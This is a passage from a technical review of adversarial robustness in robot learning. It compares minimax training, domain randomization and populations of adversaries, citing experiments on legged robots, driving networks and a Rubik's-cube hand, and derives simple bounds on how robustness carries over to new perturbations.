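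| Gestures | Standard | 98.4 | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures | Pixel changes up to 1 of 255 | 92.8 | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures | Pixel changes up to 2 of 255 | 71.9 | 18 misread gestures |
| Movement | Standard | 84.7 | Passed 7 |
| Movement | Safety level 1 | 76.8 | Passed 5 |
| Movement | Safety level 2 | 73.4 | Passed 4 |
| Movement | Safety level 3 | 53.2 | Passed 0 |

The misread gestures occurred across all the scenarios, so Lechner and colleagues classified them as transient errors. They classified the movement failures as conditional, and none of the failures as systematic. At level 1, where the robot must never drive forward if three neighboring laser beams detect something within 20 centimeters, it failed to get around boxes and through a narrow hallway. Level 2 tightened the rule to a single beam, and the robot also failed to pass through a gate. Each stricter network failed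 wherever a more lenient one had, and the failures at levels 1 and 2 happened while the robot was driving forward. This fits the idea of an easy fix, in which the robot becomes reluctant to drive forward and so avoids collisions but handles tight spaces badly.

An attack could make the standard movement network drive the robot forward with a large object 10 centimeters ahead, whereas the safety-trained networks were provably immune. The experiment shows how much that immunity worsened the robot's ordinary performance, but it did not test the robot against another family of attacks. With only seven scenarios, the difference between seven passes and five could be chance, although the steady decline to zero is very unlikely to be.

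A year later, three of the five researchers and a new colleague checked whether better methods had solved the problem. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), they tested 456 models on three tasks. The driving task comes closest to a test of transfer. Networks learned to steer from camera images taken in summer and winter, some with adversarial pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255. They then drove a simulated car 100 times each in summer, in winter, in autumn and at night.

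Most networks with standard training completed all 200 summer and winter drives, while none of those trained with large pixel changes could drive safely. In autumn and at night, conditions absent from training, adversarial training made every type of network perform worse, most of all in autumn. Darkness and fallen leaves change an image very differently from adversarial pixel changes, so this is evidence that training against one family of image perturbations can make a policy worse under another. However, the study compared networks trained in different ways from the start, not one policy before and after retraining.

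The gesture task gave more encouraging results. After standard training, the largest network, with 304 million parameters, scored 85.9% on newly collected pictures and 20.8% under attack. After strong adversarial training that also perturbed the network's own weights, it scored 88.9% on the new pictures and 89.7% under attack. Smaller networks lost a lot of accuracy when trained for the same kind of robustness, which suggests that some of the harm comes from limited capacity. VLAs are larger still, so they might suffer less. However, a small network with standard training had the highest accuracy on the new pictures, 94.1%, and Lechner and colleagues concluded that adversarial training still did more harm than good across the three tasks.

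### Training that reaches unforeseen attacks

If the trouble lies in fitting one perturbation set too closely, a less rigid set might help. This is the idea behind *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021). The Lagrangian method removes the fixed budget from the search and charges for size instead, choosing the perturbation δ that maximizes

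classification error on (x + δ) − λ · ‖δ‖₂

where x is the picture, ‖δ‖₂ is the perturbation's L2 size and λ is its price. The search takes five steps, with the price rising and the steps shrinking. Pictures that the classifier recognizes confidently receive large perturbations, and pictures that it already gets wrong receive almost none.

On CIFAR-10, the resulting classifier averaged 55.37% accuracy across seven unseen perturbations, including recoloring, warping and blur. The next best method averaged 49.44%, and ordinary L∞ training 40.84%. On a 100-class set of larger photographs, the Lagrangian method averaged 40.51% across eight unseen perturbations, and the runner-up 37.35%. Where possible, the comparison used settings that gave the methods similar accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the gain does not merely reflect higher accuracy on those pictures.

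This is good evidence that the training scheme affects how far robustness spreads, even with a single attack. Despite the averages, though, ordinary L∞ training did better against snow, and ordinary L2 training did slightly better against fog. Against one especially strong attack, which measures the size of a change by its effect on another neural network, the CIFAR-10 classifier scored only 1.5%. A rival method that trained on a faster version of the same attack scored only 5.1%.

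The proposed explanation is also incomplete. In theory, a low λ means that a slightly larger perturbation can do only slightly more damage, so a classifier should be more robust to a slightly different perturbation set. The Lagrangian classifier had the lowest measured value, 0.38. But L∞ training had a lower value than L2 training (0.63 against 0.86) and still did worse on unseen attacks.

Some methods improve robustness without an adversary. Kang and colleagues found that training on random mixtures of simple image changes raised the average score against unseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary pictures. L2 training scored much higher, at 50.7, but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about ten points.

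### From single pictures to closed-loop control

Unlike a classifier, which labels each picture separately, a robot works in a closed loop where each action changes the next observation, so errors can accumulate. A car that steers slightly wrong drifts toward the edge of the road, where the view may differ from anything in its training data and the steering gets worse. But the next image may also reveal the drift in time for the car to correct it.

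As a result, accuracy on single images is a poor predictor of success at a task. Suppose a policy misreads one frame in 100, independently, over a task of 200 frames. It fails about 87% of the time if a single misreading ruins the task, but about 2% of the time if failure takes two misreadings in a row. A robot can tolerate many transient errors unless its design makes an important action depend on one frame. The gesture-controlled robot had this weakness, since a single misread gesture could switch it on or off.

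Conditional errors are harder to recover from because they persist while the robot's situation stays the same. For example, a narrow hallway stays narrow and a tilted camera stays tilted from one frame to the next. The assumption that errors are independent then fails, and the robot may repeat an error each time it has a chance to correct it.

The conflict that Tramèr and Boneh proved may also be weaker in a closed loop, because their theorem concerns a single decision and a robot can gather more evidence by moving. If a robot tells its gripper to go right and then sees the gripper go up and to the right, it could infer that the image is rotated and compensate. This requires a policy that remembers its earlier actions and has learned to compare them with the motion it sees, rather than one that chooses each action from the current image alone.

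The driving experiment shows that results for still images do not always carry over to robots. Earlier image research had found that a smoother activation function, a component of each artificial neuron, made classifiers more robust with almost no loss of accuracy. When Lechner and colleagues built it into their steering networks, the cars drove worse. The cars' ability to correct their course at every frame also did not protect them from negative transfer, and adversarial training still hurt their driving in autumn and at night.

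## The case that breadth of training matters more than the worst case

The steering networks that drove worse in autumn had trained against only one family of image changes, and on the third view that is why they did worse. A policy can rely on an easy fix, such as opening the gripper wider, as long as the fix works for nearly everything in training. If training also includes crowded tables, heavy objects and rotated images, the wide grip starts to fail, and so do other fixes that suit only one kind of disturbance. A network has limited room to store a separate fix for every case, so at some point a more general skill becomes easier to learn. That skill may also work in cases that training left out.

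This view implies a criticism of minimax training. A search for the worst case keeps returning to the policy's weakest spot, so the policy may train heavily on very few perturbations.

### One wind or two

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary blows on it from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the same side in a given situation, the robot can learn to push back by a fixed amount. When the wind stops, the robot keeps pushing and may fall over.

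A small calculation shows what a second wind changes. Let the wind be w = +1 or w = −1, let the robot apply a fixed counterforce c, and let the penalty be the square of the total sideways force, (w + c)². Against a steady wind of +1, the best choice is c = −1. The penalty is then 0 in training, 1 in calm air and 4 if the wind turns around. If both winds are equally common in training, the average penalty is

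½(1 + c)² + ½(−1 + c)² = 1 + c²

and the best choice is c = 0. The penalty is now 1 in either wind and 0 in calm air. Training looks less successful, but the worst case has improved from 4 to 1.

The minimax objective also gives c = 0 here, because the worst wind for any c causes a penalty of (1 + |c|)². The problem comes from training against one fixed wind at a time. If the adversary responds to c = −1 by reversing the wind, the robot switches to c = +1, and the two can keep switching indefinitely. Training with both winds ends the cycle. Random gusts would not work as a substitute, as Vinitsky and colleagues point out, because strong gusts cancel out on average and never resemble a steady wind from an unknown side.

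### A chase with one opponent or many

The clearest evidence for the value of variety comes from Tang, Tan and Harada (2020), in *Learning Agile Locomotion via Adversarial Training*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to chase a floating dot that was slightly slower than the robot and used its own learned policy to escape. Coming within half a meter of the dot counted as catching it.

The robot trained to chase a dot in three rounds. In the first, the dot stood still. After each of the first two rounds, the researchers trained eight new policies, each from random starting weights, to control the dot and escape the current version of the robot. They added four of these escapees to the robot's training and set four aside for testing. Some escapees ran straight ahead at full speed, some ran in circles, and others waited for the robot and dodged at the last moment so that it overshot.

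For comparison, four other chasers were trained, one against a single escapee and three against stationary targets placed according to hand-designed patterns. The table gives the percentage of 100 episodes in which each chaser caught its target.

| Chaser trained on | Eight held-out escapees | Targets on wavy paths |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of escapees | 98 | 97 |
| Single escapee | 51 | 65 |
| Still targets in front of the robot | 30 | 61 |
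| Still targets all around the robot | 13 | 37 |
| Still targets in a zigzag | 16 | 35 |

The single escapee dodged sideways, and the chaser trained against it learned to counter this by running fast. On the wavy paths, this chaser was slightly faster than the ensemble-trained one (2.45 against 2.40 meters per second), but it could not turn sharply enough when the path curved. Its heading was off by about 25° on average, compared with 17° for the ensemble-trained chaser. Running fast is an easy fix of the kind described in the last section, and it was not enough against a more varied set of opponents.

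The 98% figure calls for some caution because the held-out escapees came from the same two rounds of training as the ones the ensemble-trained chaser had practiced against, so they were new opponents of a familiar kind. They had also trained against earlier versions of that chaser, not the final one, so this was not an adaptive test. The wavy paths are a fairer comparison because neither chaser had trained on them, and the gap there is still 32 points.

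Variety alone was not enough either. Chasers trained on the hand-designed patterns saw targets in many places but caught few of the held-out escapees. On the wavy paths, training with random targets in front of the robot gave almost the same result as training against a single escapee, and the 4-point difference is within chance. The ensemble combined variety with opponents that had searched for the chaser's weaknesses.

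Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, had already found that varied opponents helped in simulated contests such as sumo wrestling. When each player trained only against the latest version of its opponent, one often became too strong early on for the other to catch up. Drawing opponents at random from older versions made training more stable and the policies more robust. They also found that a humanoid trained for sumo withstood wind better than one trained to walk. But sumo directly rewards staying upright under shoves, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varied opponents.

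### Populations of adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the idea on perturbations of a different kind from those used in training. In their method, several adversaries start from different random weights, and one is chosen at random for each training episode. The adversary adds its own command to the robot's motors, at most a quarter as large as the policy's, and its reward is the negative of the policy's.

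They first swapped adversaries between training runs. Policies trained against one adversary earned high rewards against it but did very badly against adversaries from other runs that obeyed the same limits. Policies trained against three adversaries held up after the swap. However, each of the three may have been weaker, since together they split the training experience that a single adversary received. The reported scores also average over all three, which could hide one that was especially damaging.

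In the next, harder test, the researchers raised the friction on some parts of the robot's body and lowered it on others, in eight combinations. An adversary acting through the motors probably cannot reproduce such changes. The policies trained with domain randomization had seen random changes of mass and friction, though not these combinations. The table gives the average reward over the eight tests and ten training runs.

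| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

On Hopper, policies trained against three adversaries did nearly as well as those trained with domain randomization, without any training on friction. The gain from using several adversaries instead of one was modest on Half-Cheetah and negligible on Ant, where five did no better than one. Vinitsky and colleagues had also chosen their training settings by performance under other changes of mass and friction, so the test conditions were not entirely new. Their single adversary helped less than the one in Pinto and colleagues' study, perhaps because Pinto's adversary pushed on carefully selected body parts.

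On Hopper, rewards in the held-out tests rose with the number of adversaries up to three, then generally declined. One possible reason is that each adversary had less experience to learn from.

The Half-Cheetah results for domain randomization show that training on a broad range can do harm. The policy did well at low friction but much worse elsewhere, and its average was 35% below that of a policy trained without perturbations. When the researchers moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5 times the normal value, domain randomization became the most robust method. Averaging over Ω allows poor performance on some perturbations in exchange for better performance on others, which a minimax objective would discourage.

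Vinitsky and colleagues leave open why training against a population of adversaries helps. The policy may benefit from facing a mixture of strategies, as in the two-wind example, which would support the breadth view. But a larger population is also more likely to contain one strong adversary, so the benefit may come from a better search for the worst case.

### The Rubik's-cube hand

The most ambitious attempt to make memorizing useless was *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). The OpenAI team trained a control policy entirely in simulation and ran it on a real five-fingered hand. They varied friction, gravity, object size, motor delays, sensor noise and many other conditions. They generated disturbances using networks with random weights instead of training an adversary to search for damaging ones.

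Their method, automatic domain randomization, starts with a single simulated environment. It repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and measures how well the policy performs there. The range widens if the policy performs well enough and narrows if it performs poorly. The researchers hypothesized that the range would eventually become too wide for the network to memorize, and that a policy with memory would then have to learn to identify its environment and adjust.

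The wind example shows why memory matters. A robot with a fixed counterforce can do no better than c = 0 when the wind may come from either side. A robot with memory can infer the wind's direction from its drift during the first few steps, then cancel the wind's force.

Akkaya and colleagues measured the effect of breadth on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. They measured breadth as the average logarithm of the widths of the parameter ranges, so higher numbers mean wider ranges.

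| Training | Breadth | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | −0.348 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, XL | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, XXL | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Success on the real hand rose with breadth, but so did the amount of training. The small, medium and large policies are successive snapshots of one run, and two still larger ones come from longer runs with more computing power. The best comparison is between the policy trained on hand-set ranges and the large policy trained on automatic ones, because both trained for the same time with the same settings. The automatic ranges were typically at least 1.6 times as wide, and the policy trained on them averaged 13.3 successes, compared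 with 2.7 for the other. With ten trials each, the standard errors are 3.6 and 1.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

The two policies did about equally well in simulation, where the test ranges were close to the hand-set ones. The more broadly trained policy did better only when conditions changed. Similarly, an older policy from the same laboratory, trained with ranges tuned by hand for its setup, averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand but only 4.0 after the hardware changed.

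On the Rubik's cube, the policy trained on the broadest ranges averaged 26.8 successful moves out of the 43 needed for a full scramble, while the policy trained on hand-set ranges averaged 1.8. The more broadly trained policy completed the full sequence in two of ten trials.

Akkaya and colleagues also measured how the policy adapts, in 10,000 simulated trials of turning the cube over. The first turn took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. After they suddenly changed the physics or disabled a random joint, the policy failed more often for a while and then recovered, though never completely with a disabled joint. The new physics came from the ranges used in training, so that test measured adaptation to familiar conditions. Neither test compared the policy with a narrowly trained one, so they do not measure how much the breadth of training contributed.

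The researchers showed the most striking disturbances only on video. They put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy had not trained on any of these, but it still managed several turns and rotations each time. However, the researchers did not count successes or repeat the tests with a less broadly trained policy, so the videos show that the policy could keep working under such disturbances, but not how often, or whether the breadth of training was the reason. Some of the disturbances may also have been more like the training conditions than they look, since a glove mainly changes friction and the shape of the fingers, and training had varied both friction and geometry.

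### Random and searched perturbations from the same set

If breadth mattered more than the worst case, training on random perturbations from a wide set should prepare a policy about as well as training on perturbations found by adversarial search. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) contradicts this for a humanoid robot. It compared the two kinds of training with the same perturbation space and limits. The space was broad, including errors in the robot's sense of its own body and in its map of the terrain, changed motor commands, and weaker or stronger joints.

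At each moment, their adversary chooses whether to attack and what to change, and it receives a fixed penalty for each attack. It therefore learned to attack when the robot was about to climb a stair, and not while it was on flat ground. Training alternated between the adversary and the robot's policy. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy trained with | Tested under random perturbations | Tested under searched attacks |
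|---|---|---|
| No perturbations | 77.3 | 0.0 |
| Random perturbations | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Searched attacks | 97.4 | 95.7 |

Training on random perturbations gave no protection against searched attacks, whereas training on searched attacks also protected against random perturbations. The 95.7% may be somewhat too high, because Zhang, Cao and colleagues do not report training a new adversary against the finished policy. This doesn't affect the 0% for the randomly trained policy, since any successful attack is enough to expose a weakness.

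Zhang, Cao and colleagues did not test a family of perturbations outside the shared space. Their closest test was on real ground, where the robot attempted each of five terrains 20 times with each policy. The policy trained on attacks succeeded in 90 of its 100 attempts, and the randomly trained one in 64. The gain was largest on stairs, where success rose from 45% to 85%, but there were also gains on gravel, sand and grass. The perturbations in training could only approximate how real sand gives way underfoot, so this is some evidence of transfer beyond Ω, and it favors the searched attacks over random draws.

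An adversary that attacked at every moment made the policy cautious, and as the attack limits grew, the policy came to perform worse without perturbations than the one trained on random perturbations. When the penalty for attacking was too high, the adversary attacked too rarely for the policy to learn much.

"Breadth" can mean how many kinds of perturbation Ω contains or how evenly training samples them. The humanoid study is evidence against relying on even sampling, but it provides little evidence about whether Ω should be large. Its results do not show that a narrow search beats broad training, since both methods covered the same broad set.

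### Pushes that random testing misses

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, explain why random perturbations can leave such gaps. They trained an adversary to push a simulated four-legged robot with forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis. The adversary made the robot fall every time, while four standard tests with random pushes from the same range caused no falls in 1,000 trials.

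Unlike a source of random pushes, an adversary can time each push to the robot's movements. Suppose a fall requires ten pushes in a row, each in a particular quarter of the possible directions. Random pushes would produce that sequence about once in a million attempts, while an adversary can produce it deliberately. Training on even a very wide range of random pushes may therefore miss dangerous sequences. When Shi and colleagues added random pushes of up to 100 newtons to training, the robot withstood stronger attacks than before, but attacks within that limit still made it fall. Retraining it on attacks found by search raised the force needed to make it fall, even when they trained a new adversary against it.

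But the robustness of their retrained robots could also be very narrow. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues deliberately omitted sideways pushes from the initial training. The first adversary made the robot fall by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted leftward pushes better but remained vulnerable to rightward ones. A second adversary exploited this weakness, and another round of retraining made the robot more robust to pushes in both directions.

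This is the two-wind example on a simulated robot. Pushes to the left and right belong to the same family and require mirror-image versions of the same skill, yet robustness to one did not carry over to the other. The result is strong evidence against the idea that surviving one kind of disturbance teaches a policy to recover in general. But it comes from one experiment designed to illustrate the problem, and the remedy need not be more training. Zhang, Cao and colleagues penalized their humanoid for responding differently to mirror-image situations. With such a constraint, practice against leftward pushes should largely prepare a robot for rightward ones.

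Shi and colleagues also attacked a much more capable policy, which a team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in underground environments. The policy had been trained under varied conditions and rarely failed in the field. With small limits on each channel, no adversary could make the robot fall by changing only the user's commands, only the robot's estimate of its orientation, or only the forces on its feet. Changing any two together was enough, so testing each channel separately would have missed the weakness. On flat ground, misleading commands combined with orientation errors of up to 3° made both the simulated and the real robot fall, but errors of up to 2° did not.

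They then retrained the policy with attacks in all three channels only 5% of the time and random perturbations the rest, because too many attacks can make a policy overcautious. New adversaries failed to make the retrained robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. Its ability to follow commands hardly changed. It also looked steadier than before in outdoor trials and on a slippery wet board, but they report no success rates for these tests.

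This combination of broad random training and a small amount of training on attacks found by search has worked best in the legged-robot studies, which suggests that a strict choice between breadth and the worst case is unnecessary. But a policy that withstands a new adversary may still be unsafe. When Shi and colleagues gave an adversary the usual minimax reward, the negative of the policy's own, it never made the robot fall. An adversary with the same limits but rewarded directly for causing falls did make it fall. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee finding every weakness.

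### Where the three views part

The experiments with pushes fit parts of all three views, but nearly all the perturbations acted on the robot's balance or motion. The views differ more clearly on four questions.

| Question | Robustness carries over | Robustness stays with what was trained | Robustness depends on breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a minimax guarantee cover? | Formally only Ω, but in practice also perturbations with similar effects | Only Ω, with little protection just outside it | Only Ω, so a wider Ω is worth more than a better worst case inside it |
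| Does a new search algorithm break the policy? | Rarely, if it searches the same Ω | Often, because retraining repaired only the failures that one algorithm found | Less often if several different adversaries took part in training |
| Does the policy withstand new families and channels? | Yes, where their effects resemble those in training | No, and it may do worse than before | More often as training includes more families |
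| Do repairs carry over between physical objects and scenes? | Yes, if the failures have a common cause | No, each object or scene needs its own repair | Only after training on many objects and scenes |

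## What a minimax guarantee covers

The three views agree on the guarantee itself, which is short. If

min over ω in Ω of J(π, ω) ≥ c,

then J(π, ω) ≥ c for every ω in Ω, since no member of a set can score below the set's minimum. Outside Ω, J can take any value, including zero. Any conclusion about a perturbation there needs a further assumption that ties it to Ω. And since J is an average over episodes, a guaranteed success rate of 0.9 still permits one failure in ten under every perturbation in Ω.

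The lowest score found in testing is only an upper bound on the true minimum, so it does not guarantee performance even for perturbations inside Ω. If 0.1% of the perturbations in Ω make a policy fail every time, a test of 1,000 perturbations drawn at random has a 37% chance of missing all of them. A good search is more likely to find one, but a guarantee requires a proven lower bound on the minimum.

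*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a complete Ω for an attacker who can interfere at every step. The attacker may change the environment's state, the observation, the action and the reward, each within its own set of permitted changes. These sets can depend on what has already happened, so an altered image can be required to resemble the true one. The optimal defense keeps at least its worst-case value against every attack within these sets, whatever algorithm produced the attack. But computing that defense, even approximately, is NP-hard when the attacker can alter observations. McMahan and colleagues can compute it efficiently in many cases without observation attacks, but this is little help to a robot that works from camera images.

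### Sets built from estimation errors

Much of the theory behind minimax policies deals with a narrower problem than shoves and rotated images. A Markov decision process, the standard model of a sequence of choices, gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out that estimates of these probabilities are often far from accurate and that the best policy may be very sensitive to them. A robust Markov decision process therefore replaces each estimate with a set of candidates. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, assigns such a set to each state-action pair.

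*Robust Markov Decision Processes* builds the set from past observations so that it contains the true values with probability 1 − β, then selects the policy with the best worst case over that set. Suppose a robot has pushed a block 1,000 times and the block slid as intended 900 times. A 95% confidence interval for the chance of success is about 88% to 92%. If somebody then waxes the table and the push works only 60% of the time, the guarantee no longer applies. Collecting more data on the old table would not help, because it would only narrow the interval around 90%.

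Iyengar proves that the main results of dynamic programming, the usual way to compute an optimal policy, still hold if the sets are "rectangular". This means that an opponent can choose the worst probabilities for each state and action independently of the others. Rectangular sets are convenient to compute with, but they can be much larger than the engineer intended.

In the sideways-wind example, the wind w is +1 or −1, and the penalty at each step is (w + u)² for a counterforce u. If the wind is the same everywhere, a robot with memory incurs a penalty of 1 on the first step and then cancels the wind, for a total of 1 over ten steps. With a rectangular set, the wind may differ at each position, and the lowest total the robot can guarantee is 10, by using u = 0 throughout. If the wind reversed at every step, the robot with memory would incur a total of 1 + 9 · 4 = 37, because its counterforce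 would always add to the new wind. Its guaranteed total of 1 holds only when the wind is constant.

### When a new perturbation has a familiar effect

One way to extend a guarantee is to show that the new perturbation does the same thing as one already in Ω. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call an adversary "foreseen" if the training set contains everything it can do. Its worst attack can then do no more damage than the worst one in training. For a robot, the effects are what matter. If Ω contains action errors e of up to some budget b, then it also covers a push as long as, in every state the robot reaches,

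next state under the push = f(s, a + e; μ) for some e no larger than b.

For example, suppose a 2-kilogram cart has a motor that can exert up to 10 newtons in either direction. The policy chooses the force u, and Ω contains all sequences of errors of up to 2 newtons in that force, including errors that depend on u.

| Change | Equivalent error in the motor's force | Within the budget of 2 newtons? |
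|---|---|---|
| Push of 1.5 newtons | 1.5 newtons | Yes |
| Push of 3 newtons | 3 newtons | No |
| Cart 20% heavier | Up to 1.7 newtons | Yes |
| Cart 30% heavier | Up to 2.3 newtons | Only if the policy never uses more than 8.7 newtons |

Coverage can depend on the policy as well as on the perturbation, as the last row shows. The blended adversary of Tessler and colleagues has a tenth of the control. When the policy applies full force, this adversary could imitate a cart up to 25% heavier by always commanding the opposite of the policy's action.

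Pushes and action errors are no longer equivalent when the motor is at its limit. If the policy outputs 10 newtons, an error of +1.5 changes nothing, because the motor cannot go higher. A push of 1.5 newtons in the same direction raises the total force to 11.5, so even the small push in the table then lies outside Ω. A push of 25 newtons lies outside Ω at any budget, because it leaves a net force of 15 newtons even with the motor in full reverse, and action errors alone can never produce more than 10.

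Lost contact causes a similar problem. Suppose a gripper squeezes a block from two sides with 10 newtons each, and the coefficient of friction is 0.5. Ignoring the block's weight, friction can resist a force of 2 · 0.5 · 10 = 10 newtons. A 6-newton push on the block passes through to the arm and acts like a 6-newton error in the arm's own force, but a 12-newton push makes the block slip out of the grip. An error in the arm's motion could lead to the same state only by jerking the block hard enough to shake it loose. Inclusion would hold for the 200-newton push that Guo and colleagues tested only if action errors of 0.03 could move the arm and objects in every way that the push could.

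Robustness can also look like transfer to new perturbations when training already covered them. Dai and colleagues point to an earlier method that trained classifiers on image changes up to a limit on visible difference. The classifiers resisted several attacks absent from training, but the training attack was stronger than any of these, and the set of image changes it allowed already contained a large portion of them.

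### When a new perturbation is only close to a familiar one

The other way to extend a guarantee is to assume continuity, so that a slightly different perturbation changes performance only slightly. For changes in the dynamics, we can state this exactly. Let P be the transition probabilities under some member of Ω, and P′ those under the new perturbation. The total variation distance d between them is the largest amount by which the probability of any event differs between P and P′. If d = 0.01, no event's probability changes by more than one percentage point at any step.

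Let V(s) and V′(s) be the policy's expected total reward from state s under P and P′, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as that of the step before. Let span(V) be the difference between V in the best state and V in the worst. Each value is the immediate reward, which is the same in both cases, plus γ times the average value of the next state. Subtracting one from the other gives

V′(s) − V(s) = γ · E_P′[V′ − V] + γ · (E_P′[V] − E_P[V]),

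where E_P and E_P′ are averages over the next state. Call the largest difference between V′ and V in any state Δ. The average of V′ − V cannot exceed Δ. The expression in parentheses cannot exceed d · span(V), which is the cost of moving a probability of d from the best state to the worst. Therefore

Δ ≤ γ · Δ + γ · d · span(V), or

Δ ≤ γ · d · span(V) / (1 − γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the total reward is at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the span is also 100, a distance of d = 0.01 allows a loss of

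0.99 · 0.01 · 100 / 0.01 = 99.

A policy with a guaranteed total of 100 inside Ω would have a guaranteed total of only 1 just outside it.

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, prove a similar bound for an agent that shares its environment with another. If an attacker controls the other agent with probability ε at each step, the first agent's value changes by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². Liu and colleagues infer that an attacker needs a large enough ε to do serious damage, though they concede the bound may be loose when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, an ε of only 0.5% brings the bound to 100, the most the agent could lose.

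These bounds are so weak because they allow for mistakes that the policy can never undo. Suppose a robot earns one point for every step in which it holds a cup. It never drops the cup under P, but under P′ it drops it with 1% probability per step. If it cannot pick the cup up again, its expected total falls from 100 to 1/(1 − 0.99 · 0.99), or about 50. If it always recovers the cup one step later, it loses only one point per drop. The span is then 1 instead of 100, and the bound allows a loss of at most 0.99.

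This makes the argument that robustness carries over more precise. If a policy can recover from any state, its span is small and its performance declines slowly outside Ω. But the span must be small over every state the new perturbation can lead to, and the policy may never have visited some of them in training.

Total variation is also a poor measure of closeness for a robot because it ignores the distance between outcomes. If a deterministic simulator puts an object 1 millimeter farther to the left, the old and new outcomes don't overlap, so d = 1 and the bound is useless. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 millimeter would reduce d to about 0.38, which is still far too large. A bound based on physical distance would have to assume that performance varies smoothly with position. That assumption often fails where objects touch, since a 1-millimeter shift can prevent a plug from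 entering its socket.

### Two sensors

Retraining can also make a policy worse outside Ω, even if it solves the minimax problem perfectly. Suppose a policy estimates an object's position from two sensors, A and B, as

w · A + (1 − w) · B.

Either sensor may be off by up to 10 centimeters while the other stays accurate. The table gives the largest resulting error in centimeters.

| Policy | Weight on A | A fails | B fails |
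|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | ½ | 5 | 5 |
| Minimax training against failures of A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Minimax training against failures of A or B | ½ | 5 | 5 |

Training against A alone moves all the weight to B. This guarantees zero error for that Ω, the best possible result, but doubles the error when B fails. Training against both restores the equal weights. Many VLAs can similarly rely on an external camera or one on the robot's wrist, and training that perturbs only the external image would favor reliance on the wrist camera. Liu and colleagues warn that in contests between agents, retraining against one strong opponent can also make an agent worse against others.

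Whether a success rate reveals the harm depends on how accurate the robot has to be. If the task tolerates a gripper error of 6 centimeters, the original policy succeeds whichever sensor is off. The policy retrained against A fails when B is off by 10 centimeters, so transfer is −100 percentage points. If the task tolerates an error of only 4 centimeters, the original policy fails whichever sensor is off, and transfer is zero.

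Adding perturbations to Ω helps only if the policy can reduce the error under the worst of them. If both sensors are off by 10 centimeters in the same direction, the error is 10 centimeters whatever the weights. When Ω includes that case, every weighting has the same worst-case error, so the minimax objective does not favor equal weights over relying on B alone.

The conflict between the sensors also depends on what the policy can do. With a third sensor, it could use the median of the readings, so a single failure would cause no error. The classifiers in Tramèr and Boneh's proof had no comparable option.

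### A bound for unforeseen attacks

Dai and colleagues looked for conditions under which robustness extends to a larger set than the one used in training. They studied image classifiers, which they split into a feature extractor h, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a final stage that turns those numbers into a label. For a perturbation set N, they define

variation(h, N) = the average over pictures x of the largest distance between h(x₁) and h(x₂),

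where x₁ and x₂ are any two versions of x that N allows. Let S be the training set of perturbations and T a larger set that contains it. If the final stage can magnify a difference by a factor of at most σ, and the loss function by at most ρ, then

loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρ · σ · variation(h, T).

For each picture, the proof compares the most damaging version in S with the most damaging one in T. Both belong to T, so their features differ by no more than the variation over T, and their losses differ by no more than ρσ times that variation.

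T is unknown during training, so nobody can measure the variation over it. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function φ, with φ(0) = 0, that bounds the variation over T in terms of the variation over S. For example, if h is linear and T allows changes twice as large as S, then φ(x) = 2x. If such a function exists, reducing the variation over S also reduces the bound for T.

In the two-sensor example, no such function exists. Here the feature is the position estimate, and S contains only errors in A. With all the weight on B, the variation over S is zero. But an error in B can still shift the estimate by anywhere from −10 to +10 centimeters, a variation of 20 centimeters, which is more than φ(0) = 0 allows.

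An expansion function may offer little protection even when one exists. Suppose that in training, sensor A can be off by up to 10 centimeters and sensor B by up to 1. The minimax solution weights A by 1/11 and B by 10/11, so the error is 0.9 centimeters whichever sensor fails. Errors of 10 centimeters in B are ten times as large as those in training, so φ(x) = 10x, which allows the error to grow to 9.1 centimeters. The error reaches that limit if B fails completely, compared with 5 centimeters before retraining.

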